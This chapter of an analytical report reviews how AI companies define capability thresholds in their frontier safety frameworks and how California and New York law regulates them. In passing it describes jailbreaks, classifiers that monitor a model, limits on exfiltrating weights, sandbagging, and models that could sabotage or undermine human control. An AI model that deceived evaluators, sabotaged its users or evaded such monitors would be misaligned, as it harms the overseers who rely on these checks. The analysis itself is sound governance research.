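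Version 2.0 also specified which security level each CCL required, which version 1.0 had not done. It used a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute, for protecting model weights from increasingly capable attackers. It recommended level 2 for the weapons and cyberattack thresholds, and level 3 or 4 for those on AI research. Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that it meant RAND's general principles and not the concrete measures RAND had listed, so the levels were less firm than they look. The company also called them recommendations for the whole industry, and added that its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". That works as a wider escape clause than Anthropic's, since it didn't require a rival to be close to causing serious harm. Version 3.0 dropped that sentence, although the company still wrote that its recommendations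 would be of limited use unless everyone followed them.

Version 2.0 also introduced a figure for cyberattacks. A model crossed the threshold if it cut the cost of a high-impact attack by "an order of magnitude or more" compared with using the AI tools of 2024. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed this figure and the one for AI research. A model now crossed the cyber threshold if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment.

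That description is half right. The new wording is closer to what people fear, because a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack matters only if it leads to more harm. But a tester can at least try to estimate what an attack would cost, while nobody can observe expected harm. Koessler and colleagues described the same trade-off between thresholds based on risk and thresholds based on capability.

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research moved in the opposite direction, from what a model could do to what it has already done. The company said it did not expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it did, so its own rate of progress was good evidence of what its models could contribute. This is sensible, and probably better than a set of test questions. But a model now reaches the threshold only after it has sped up research, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

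In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for "significant but not severe" harm. One level covers weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. The company also raised the recommended security for misuse thresholds to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against dishonest employees and well-resourced criminal groups. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed both changes but complained that outsiders could not tell a significant weapons risk from a severe one. The reviewer also found that the new governance section did not name who could block a release.

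Version 3.1 is clearer about alert thresholds, which Google DeepMind can base on test results, expert judgement or other evidence. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the CCL, the company may update the threshold. Some freedom of this kind is necessary with proxy tests. Anthropic had allowed itself something similar in 2023, but only with its board's approval. None of the four versions of Google DeepMind's framework gives a value for any alert threshold, so the company can move one without changing the document.

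### Frameworks that relied on one figure

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose a trigger that anyone could check. If one of its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench at the end of training, Magic would add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before releasing the model or developing it much further. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, and its maintainers keep adding new ones so that models are less likely to have seen the answers in training.

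Magic used a score of 50 percent to decide when to write the rest of its policy, not to show that a model was dangerous. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers behind the leading companies, works similarly. A developer runs general tests that take little effort while its models are well behind, and starts thorough testing once they get closer. This is a reasonable way for a small company to save effort. But contest problems are short and self-contained, and Magic's main worries were cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and possibly biological weapons. Coding skill is relevant to the first three but is a poor guide to the risk from biological weapons.

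The best models have since scored far above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, but METR was still quoting that figure from Magic's policy in December 2025. Because reaching it only triggered more testing, an outdated figure errs toward caution and would lead Magic to do some work early. An outdated figure would be much worse in a rule that cleared models for release.

Magic had a second trigger, which rises as the field advances. It would test a model for dangerous capabilities before public release if the model exceeded the current frontier of coding performance. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, also used a moving comparison, but to clear models. It presumes that a model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that testers have found to be definitely below. This rule won't go out of date as scores rise, but G42 relies on someone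 else's tests, and a model can score lower on the benchmarks and still be better at the task the threshold covers.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to evaluate its systems every three months for the risk of losing control of them, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Both figures appear in the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, but the sixfold figure means something different there. Google DeepMind applied it to effective compute, and estimated that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. Naver applied it to performance and suggested the amount of computing as an indicator. But there is no agreed scale for measuring whether one model performs six times as well as another, and six times the computing does not make a model six times as capable.

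Naver's two figures determine when it should check for danger, but they don't measure the danger itself. METR found no capability threshold in Naver's framework that would define what to check for, so a company could follow this timetable exactly and never learn anything that obliged it to act. In December 2025, METR was still quoting both Naver's figures and Magic's score, ten months after Google DeepMind had dropped its own figures.

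xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, went furthest in using scores as limits. It met the Paris date with a draft dated 10 February, which it expected to apply to future models "not currently in development". The draft therefore covered none of the models that xAI had already released or was building. It gave examples of benchmark scores that might become thresholds, and xAI planned to publish an update within three months. xAI's next version is dated 20 August 2025, more than three months after that deadline.

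Under the August framework, xAI would release a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 50 percent on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure to make a false statement with its answers without that pressure. xAI used this threshold to address the risk of loss of control, but even a much lower limit would provide little evidence about that risk. A model might work against its operators in only a few high-stakes situations, which an average over test prompts could easily miss. Stein-Perlman's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) concludes that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk".

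xAI approached misuse in a similar way, by limiting how often a model may answer restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. This is nearer to the feared harm than MASK, because a model that never answers such requests gives little help to an attacker who can reach it only through xAI's service. But an attacker can ask again. Suppose that a model answers one restricted query in 20. If each attempt is independent, someone who words the request in 14 different ways has a slightly better than even chance of an answer (1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup> ≈ 0.51). Stein-Perlman had made a related point about the February draft. xAI's figures were targets for a model with its safeguards on, so the result would depend on how hard the testers tried to get round them. He wanted a skilled team to attack the safeguards and either fail or find the effort too expensive to be worthwhile.

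The coding score in Magic's trigger rises as models improve, whether or not anyone is thinking about the framework, while a rate of dishonesty or refusal depends heavily on what the developer trains for. Training on prompts that resemble the test may also improve the score more than the behaviour. xAI planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks, and has since replaced the framework twice. The version of 31 December 2025 has a new name and quotes a legal definition of catastrophic risk. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) sorts the behaviours it tests into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities with both good and harmful uses.

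### General wording at Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

The three largest companies that wrote frameworks for the Paris date used no numbers in their thresholds. Meta described outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skills consistently carry out complex laboratory work for biological weapons. That scenario is far closer to the feared harm than any coding score, but it doesn't give testers a specific result that would show the threshold had been reached.

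Meta's highest threshold applied to models that would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, and Meta would stop development if it could not reduce the risk. Taken literally, a model would not meet this threshold, however dangerous it was, if a competitor had already released one that gave the same help. Meta's second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, still defines its thresholds by outcomes and adds loss of control to the cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks covered in the first.

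Amazon's thresholds covered capabilities that could cause "severe public safety risks". Amazon would apply appropriate safeguards when its evaluations demonstrated that a model had crossed a threshold, so an inconclusive test would not trigger stronger ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy placed the burden of proof on showing that a model had not crossed a threshold.

Microsoft sorted models into low, medium, high and critical risk using "qualitative capability thresholds", which it defended as offering "important flexibility" while people were still learning how to assess the risks. For example, a model reached the high level for weapons if it gave a "meaningful uplift" to someone with a science education trying to develop and deliver a known threat. Microsoft left the judgement of test results open, but it committed to running a first round of tests on its models at least every six months to catch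 improvements made after training.

This division seems better than Naver's, since Microsoft had risk levels that its test results could inform. It is also close to the approach Anthropic had adopted by then, though Anthropic's safeguards were much more detailed.

### If a sceptic were in charge

Stein-Perlman thought that most of the documents published for the Paris summit committed companies to very little. He imagined a maximally lazy framework with vague or extremely high thresholds, poor or unspecified tests, a promise to make the model safe instead of particular safeguards, and nobody to check. He thought this would be hardly better than a bare promise to release models safely, and that the new frameworks were basically like it. A reader objected that xAI's figures were concrete and not especially high, and Stein-Perlman conceded the point about thresholds.

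Late in 2024 Stein-Perlman had quoted a more demanding standard, the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher well known for dismissing fears of catastrophe. A company's framework passes if another developer could adopt it as binding policy, put someone in charge who thinks the concerns behind it are mostly nonsense, and still behave safely, or at least fail visibly and with somebody held accountable. He believed that nobody knew how to write a framework that passed without being extremely conservative. It is hard to design good tests for a dangerous ability in advance and to know which safeguards will be enough.

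The general frameworks fail this test. A sceptic at Amazon could decide that no evaluation had *demonstrated* a dangerous capability, and one at Google DeepMind could decide that no improvement was material. The frameworks with a single figure do a little better. A sceptic at Magic could not deny that a model had scored 55 percent on LiveCodeBench and would have to write the promised tests, but could make them as weak as he liked. At xAI, he could train the model until it met the limit on MASK and stop there. The figures help mainly with the second half of the test, because they make a breach easy to see. They do much less to make anyone behave safely, because the harm could occur without a breach.

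Stein-Perlman did not think more figures would be enough. He agreed that turning thresholds into tests was "genuinely hard", and he thought some companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had run almost decent tests despite weak documents. He again called for outside auditors to comment publicly on whether the tests and the framework were adequate, and he wanted companies to publish enough about their tests for others to judge them.

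The usual defence of these frameworks is that they were early versions that the companies meant to revise. Google DeepMind called its first version "exploratory" and expected it to "evolve substantially", and all twelve policies that METR examined provided for updates in some way. In its post on version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) argued that an "open, iterative, and collaborative approach" would help establish common standards. This is consistent with Schuett and colleagues' advice to begin with principles. A company that had committed to a poorly chosen numerical threshold in 2024 might also have spent the next year defending it.

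The defence is weaker because the revisions did not fully fill in what the early versions left open. Google DeepMind's revisions assigned security levels to its thresholds, added an earlier tier of risk and explained its process in more detail. But they also removed the testing intervals and the figures in its thresholds. Version 1.0 had offered a choice between a hold and extra protocols, while later versions left more to the company's judgement of what was acceptable. Since version 3.0, the company has also promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, so the fixed dates now apply more to reviewing the document than to testing the models.

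## The first high levels triggered, 2025 to early 2026

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both expected that their next models might need the stronger safeguards their frameworks described. Neither had yet released a model that needed them. Both companies revised their frameworks shortly before they had to apply them.

### OpenAI keeps two levels

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework on 15 April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) drops the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in the company's work. It keeps High and Critical, which the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls "two clear thresholds that map to specific operational commitments".

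OpenAI defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three categories. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Category | High | Critical |
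|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
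| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model against theft; for the first two categories, also have safeguards against misuse before outside release | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

Only the Critical threshold for self-improvement specifies a rate of progress. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its reasoning model o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 rate.

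Dropping the Low and Medium levels made little practical difference. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below after safeguards, so the line between Medium and High was the only one that affected a release. A rise from Low to Medium did not change what OpenAI had to do, though it might have given outsiders some early warning.

OpenAI also narrowed what it tracked. A capability now gets thresholds only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, alongside autonomous replication and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Requiring that a danger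 be measurable is reasonable, since a threshold that nobody can test is not much use, but it means that whether a danger comes with a duty to stop depends partly on how easy it is to test.

Version 2's treatment of safeguards is a clear improvement. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI scored a model again with its safeguards on. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that this was inadequate because safeguards usually work when a tester simply asks a dangerous question, but a determined user can get round them. Under version 2, a model rated High keeps that rating even with safeguards on, and OpenAI has to show separately that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

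The framework doesn't define "sufficiently". The critique points out that the risk from any dangerous capability, at any level, should be sufficiently minimised, so the phrase gives almost no guidance here. OpenAI gave examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but wrote that readers should not take them as "a definitive checklist". The thresholds are also vague. According to the critique, High in biology could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices to make a weapon, or enabling all of them. In cybersecurity, a model could make human attackers far more effective without "automating" anything.

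OpenAI's framework is also unclear about what is required once a model reaches the High cyber threshold. It calls for safeguards against misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, before OpenAI uses a High cyber model widely inside the company. But this requirement can be read as applying only to models that can also work for long periods without direction, and the ambiguity later led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. The missing Critical safeguards did not become pressing until August 2026.

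To decide whether a model is High, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with "indicative thresholds", which it sets in advance but does not publish in the framework. If the model scores below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is not High and recommend no further action. If it scores above them, the group can declare that the model has crossed the High threshold or ask for a deeper study. Using proxy tests this way is sensible, provided that the testers draw out the model's full capabilities. OpenAI concedes that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what users may later achieve but, as the critique notes, it mentions no safety buffer to allow for this.

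Version 2 also has an escape clause. If a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm "rigorously" that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove it. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's clause, which could apply when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. But safeguards can be more protective than a careless rival's and still be weak. The critique welcomes the clause because it considers relaxing requirements openly better than doing so quietly, but it doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than the rival as promised.

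### Anthropic's revisions of March and May

Anthropic made smaller changes. In version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, it added a second weapons threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. A model would cross this threshold if it enabled a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to approach the level of a world-class state programme.

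Anthropic also split its AI research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that Anthropic had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. AI R&D-5 covered a model that could cause the thousandfold yearly growth in effective compute. It required at least ASL-4 security, which would have to stop theft by states. The split makes sense because doubling the pace of the whole field takes far more capability than doing a junior researcher's job.

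In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before training a model that needed the level below. It said that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and that the promise therefore added needless complexity. It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that Anthropic released an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, although Anthropic's own changelog records the decision under March 2025. The objection is somewhat weakened because, since 2024, ASL-4 had referred to a set of safeguards. To show that a model did not need them, Anthropic only had to compare it with the higher thresholds, which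 it had written down. But the original promise was also meant to make the company work out the next safeguards before it was in a hurry, and the new promise does not do this.

Version 2.2, released on 14 May, changed one footnote. The security standard still lists employees among the attackers it has to stop, but the new footnote excludes all insiders who have standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. In March, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time on 22 May, eight days after the change.

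Anthropic gave reasons for each threshold that required the standard. It said the weapons threat depended on many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) than through theft. The few employees able to steal a model did not change that risk much. For AI research, the main worry was sabotage by the model itself, which does not require theft.

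Critics objected to the timing, because a company that weakens a requirement just before it has to meet it makes the requirement look meaningless. They also doubted that the change was minor, since Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees had such access or what counted as a system that processes weights. Anthropic's reasons do not fully answer these criticisms. A single insider who put the weights online could give everyone a model without safeguards, so it is not very reassuring that few people could steal them. And if theft hardly matters to the AI research threshold, it is hard to see why that threshold required a standard against theft.

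### ASL-3 without a finding

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standards and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under ASL-2.

Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold and needed ASL-3, but "could not rule out the need". Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3, though it showed some improvement on proxy tasks for biological weapons. After releasing that model, Anthropic decided to prepare the safeguards for its next leading model whether or not it had found them necessary. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, including those on acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

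Anthropic's policy required added caution whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold. The announcement presents this as a voluntary precaution, with Anthropic writing that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". Users would see the same safeguard either way, but Anthropic could drop a voluntary one at any time. To drop a required one, it first had to make the case that the model was safe enough without it.

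Under OpenAI's framework, a finding that a model has crossed a threshold triggers safeguards, but OpenAI also promised to begin work on them once a model seemed likely to cross one. In June 2025, before it had found any model to be High, it announced that it was preparing for models with High biological capability. The next month it treated its ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that the agent had reached the threshold.

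In practice, the trigger had thus changed from "has been reached" to "cannot be ruled out". A good argument for this change is that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards could do much more harm than adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm, and that releasing a dangerous model without them does 50. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2 percent (1 ÷ 50). A developer that waits for proof would leave them off even if that chance were 50 percent.

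The trigger also gives companies more reason to test well. A company that must add safeguards unless it can show safety can't avoid them by testing badly, as it could if they were required only on proof of danger. Anthropic also noted that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, so a company that waited for an answer would have to delay the release or release the model without knowing.

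The argument depends on the safeguards being practical. Those for ASL-3 were demanding but possible. At the higher thresholds, the old policy seemed to require a long pause. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. But under a rule to act when in doubt, the people who decide whether there is doubt would also bear the burden of acting, so they have an incentive to decide there isn't any.

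### How a standard became a set of controls

The ASL-3 deployment standard required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. To make this specific enough for engineers to build, Anthropic first decided which misuse to guard against. Its biosecurity advisers thought a model would help an attacker mostly through repeated conversations over a long project, not by supplying single facts. Anthropic therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions. It did not aim to stop a user from learning the chemical formula of sarin, which is easy to find elsewhere.

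The main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor users' requests and the main model's answers and block harmful material as it appears. Anthropic listed prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses and uses in between, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell the three kinds apart. At first the classifiers targeted only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

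Slower monitoring programs looked for attacks that the classifiers had missed. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, hired firms to watch for them on forums and black markets, and planned to repair its defences within days or weeks of discovering one. Vetted customers with legitimate work in biology could apply for exemptions.

The security standard was just as general, requiring Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". To meet it, the company added more than 100 new controls, many of them standard practice elsewhere, such as allowing only approved software on staff laptops. An employee who wanted access to the weights needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Under the May footnote, ASL-3 did not have to stop anyone who could ask for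 this access.

Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, a control it considered more unusual. The limit works because model weights are large. If they take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. At one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, giving the security team a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and had not yet lowered the limits as far as it wanted.

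In May 2025 Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security and related areas, just inside the 5 to 10 percent range in its policy, and described this as "fulfilling this commitment". The policy had given the range as an estimate of what good security would need, but the company was now treating it as a threshold to meet. The share had fallen from about 8 percent a year earlier. That doesn't necessarily mean security got worse, since a growing company can hire more security staff while their share falls, so the percentage is a poor measure of security.

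Karnofsky considers the classifiers a partial success. Many teams with other priorities had to help build them into products, keep them cheap, handle complaints about wrongly blocked questions, and persuade partners to run them too. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same resistance to jailbreaks without something very much like its policy, because the policy made the goal public and gave staff a reason to cooperate. Writing up the safeguards also helped, because when someone proposed weakening one, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. But he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

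Staff disagreed about what the security work was meant to achieve. Some thought ASL-3 meant that even a skilled engineer with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. Others thought the standard did not cover such people. The May footnote supports the second reading. Karnofsky thinks the stricter goal was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic would probably have met the looser one even without limits on outgoing data. Yet those limits received much of the attention. He considers them a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected the many small, dull improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks.

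In 2024, Anthropic replaced its list of controls with outcomes to avoid a common problem with checklists, but a few prominent controls still came to stand for the whole standard. This happened because staff needed particular tasks to work on and chose some that were easy to name, and because the wording did not specify how much protection was enough.

### The zone of ambiguity

Once Anthropic had activated ASL-3, it tried to find out whether Opus 4 had needed it. This proved harder than writing the threshold.

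In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic specified that the people a model might "significantly help" would have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Testers were to compare full access to the model with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic admitted that this comparison was hard to make. A control group recruited today would use today's internet, which may already include help from AI. Anthropic also kept a list of specific weapons capabilities that would lead it to add stronger safeguards. It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes, so the public could not read the most concrete form of the threshold.

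In February 2026, Anthropic described the result as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these proxy tests did not show that the risk was high, because they can only rule out a capability.

Anthropic then supported what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, a more realistic test in which people do practical laboratory work instead of answering questions or writing plans. It reported that the results "remain ambiguous", partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within nine months of activating ASL-3. Even a clear result for an older model would have revealed little about the newer ones, unless it showed that the older model was already dangerous.

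Anthropic's announcement gave no figures and no details of the trial's design. On the same day, Karnofsky mentioned a "well-resourced randomized controlled trial", presumably the same one, whose results were not yet out. Readers therefore had to take the company's word that the evidence was ambiguous. The claim is fairly credible, because Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from admitting that it could not tell whether its expensive safeguards were necessary.

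Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. A precautionary trigger cannot do this, because a company's inability to rule out a risk justifies protecting its own model but gives others only a weak reason to change course. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a company would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough to convince the world. A clearer definition of the threshold would not have solved this problem, because the evidence was missing for any plausible definition.

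### Could Claude replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic had a similar difficulty with AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It is no easier to test than "significantly help", though it sounds more concrete. A researcher's job includes choosing what to try, noticing mistakes and working with colleagues for months, and no short test covers all of that.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could at first rule out both AI research thresholds by showing that a model had not reached the lower checkpoint for autonomy, a set of software tasks that take an expert a few hours. Once a model reached that checkpoint, someone had to judge whether it could do a researcher's whole job.

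On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had given the same warning about the previous model, Opus 4.5, and so had promised at that model's launch to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports assess the risk that a model with goals of its own would use its position to undermine the people relying on it. Anthropic published an external version of the Opus 4.6 report with the announcement.

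The promise was a practical way to avoid the problem, because staff who could not agree on what a junior researcher does could still compare a new model with Opus 4.5, although they might disagree about whether it was "clearly" more capable. The reports also included much of what the affirmative case required at AI R&D-4 would have included, and Anthropic had already adopted ASL-3 security. The company was therefore doing most of what the threshold required while maintaining that no model had crossed it.

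This was cautious, but Anthropic had handled Opus 4 differently. Doubt about whether that model had crossed the weapons threshold had led the company to act as though it had. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged growing doubt but still announced that the model had not crossed the threshold under review. The policy's rule was the same in both cases. Anthropic may have had enough evidence to meet that rule, but if the evidence was largely subjective, outsiders could not easily check whether the company had ruled out the threshold or only concluded that the model probably fell short. Anthropic rewrote the threshold later in 2026.

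### A proposal for measurable criteria

One response to this uncertainty is to decide before the experiment exactly what would count as crossing a threshold. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, tried this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They tested a frontier model before its release.

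The researchers first defined who counted as a non-expert. In biology, for example, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not completed a degree in the field. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527, who wrote plans for imaginary attacks but did not carry out any part of them. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios gave the attacker $7,500 and a goal of at least 100 casualties, while the nuclear scenario involved smuggling material with a larger budget.

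The participants worked in three groups. One group had only the internet, another had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan with the internet and then revised it with the model the next day. This let the researchers measure separately whether the model helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one. Sixty-seven experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

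The model counted as providing "material uplift" only if it improved at least one score by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10 percent of the scale, for both new and revised plans. The researchers also corrected for the number of comparisons, since a study that makes many will find some differences by chance. With 20 comparisons, for example, the usual 5 percent limit for significance would shrink to 0.25 percent for each.

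| Domain | Material uplift | Rated expert-level or better | Lowest average estimate that an attacker would deliver the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% |

Gupta and colleagues had set 10 percent as the threshold for expert-level instruction, and the model exceeded it in every domain. They concluded that such instruction had become a baseline ability and no longer distinguished one risk from another. Anthropic's experience with its quick tests was consistent with this. The model provided material uplift only in the radiological domain. The developers then trained the model against the dangerous uses they had found and updated the content filter. When they repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the criteria.

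This rule improves on "meaningful assistance" because another team could apply it and check whether it got the same answer. The study was also far larger than the earlier RAND trial that Gupta and colleagues describe, which compared 15 teams and found no significant difference for models from 2023. But the numbers still depend partly on judgement, since the researchers chose some of the marks in discussion with experts and expect to recalibrate them as models improve.

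The requirement for a rise of 10 percent of the scale is especially questionable for rare events. A model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 2 percent to 8 percent would quadruple it but still fall short, because the increase is only six points. In biology, one average estimate of successful delivery was just 7 percent with the model's help, so that measure could not have shown a ten-point rise. The model could still have met the criterion through other scores, such as the accuracy of a plan, but the test was least sensitive on the measure closest to actual harm.

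The framework also reverses the change that Anthropic's policy had made to the burden of proof. Like Amazon's own safety framework, it requires evidence that demonstrates uplift, rather than evidence that rules it out. Its several conditions make a false alarm unlikely, but they also make it easier to miss a real but modest effect. A negative result therefore means that the researchers did not find material uplift by their definition, which is not enough for a developer that has promised to rule the capability out. That developer could use the same experiment, but it would have to work out how large an effect the data still allow, and decide in advance how large an effect it could accept.

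## Company thresholds under law, 2025 to 2026

California was the first American state to make developers follow the safety frameworks they publish. Its governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York passed a similar law, and the European Union arrived at similar requirements through a code of practice. All three require companies to have capability thresholds but leave companies to set them, and all three add dates and required items.

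### California

Most of SB 53's duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including security, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. One of the ten is how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't specify what a threshold should be or how to test for it. Thresholds "may" have several tiers, so a single tier is enough.

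California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm" on a much larger scale. A threshold designed for harm on that scale could miss a model that poses a catastrophic risk under California's law, and the company has to work out for itself how to cover such models.

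The law's deadlines are more definite. A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The rule still improves on voluntary practice, under which companies have made some revisions without disclosing them.

The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and reports to the office in writing.

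A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. Amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. For a company with the minimum revenue set by the law, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's SB 53, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) did this by repealing and replacing the original text. Much of the new text matches SB 53 word for word, including the definition of catastrophe, the ten matters, the yearly review and the 30-day deadline. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's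 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York's law differs from California's in small ways that mostly make the duties firmer. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Under New York's law, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. A developer that wants to depart from New York's three-month schedule for internal-use summaries needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

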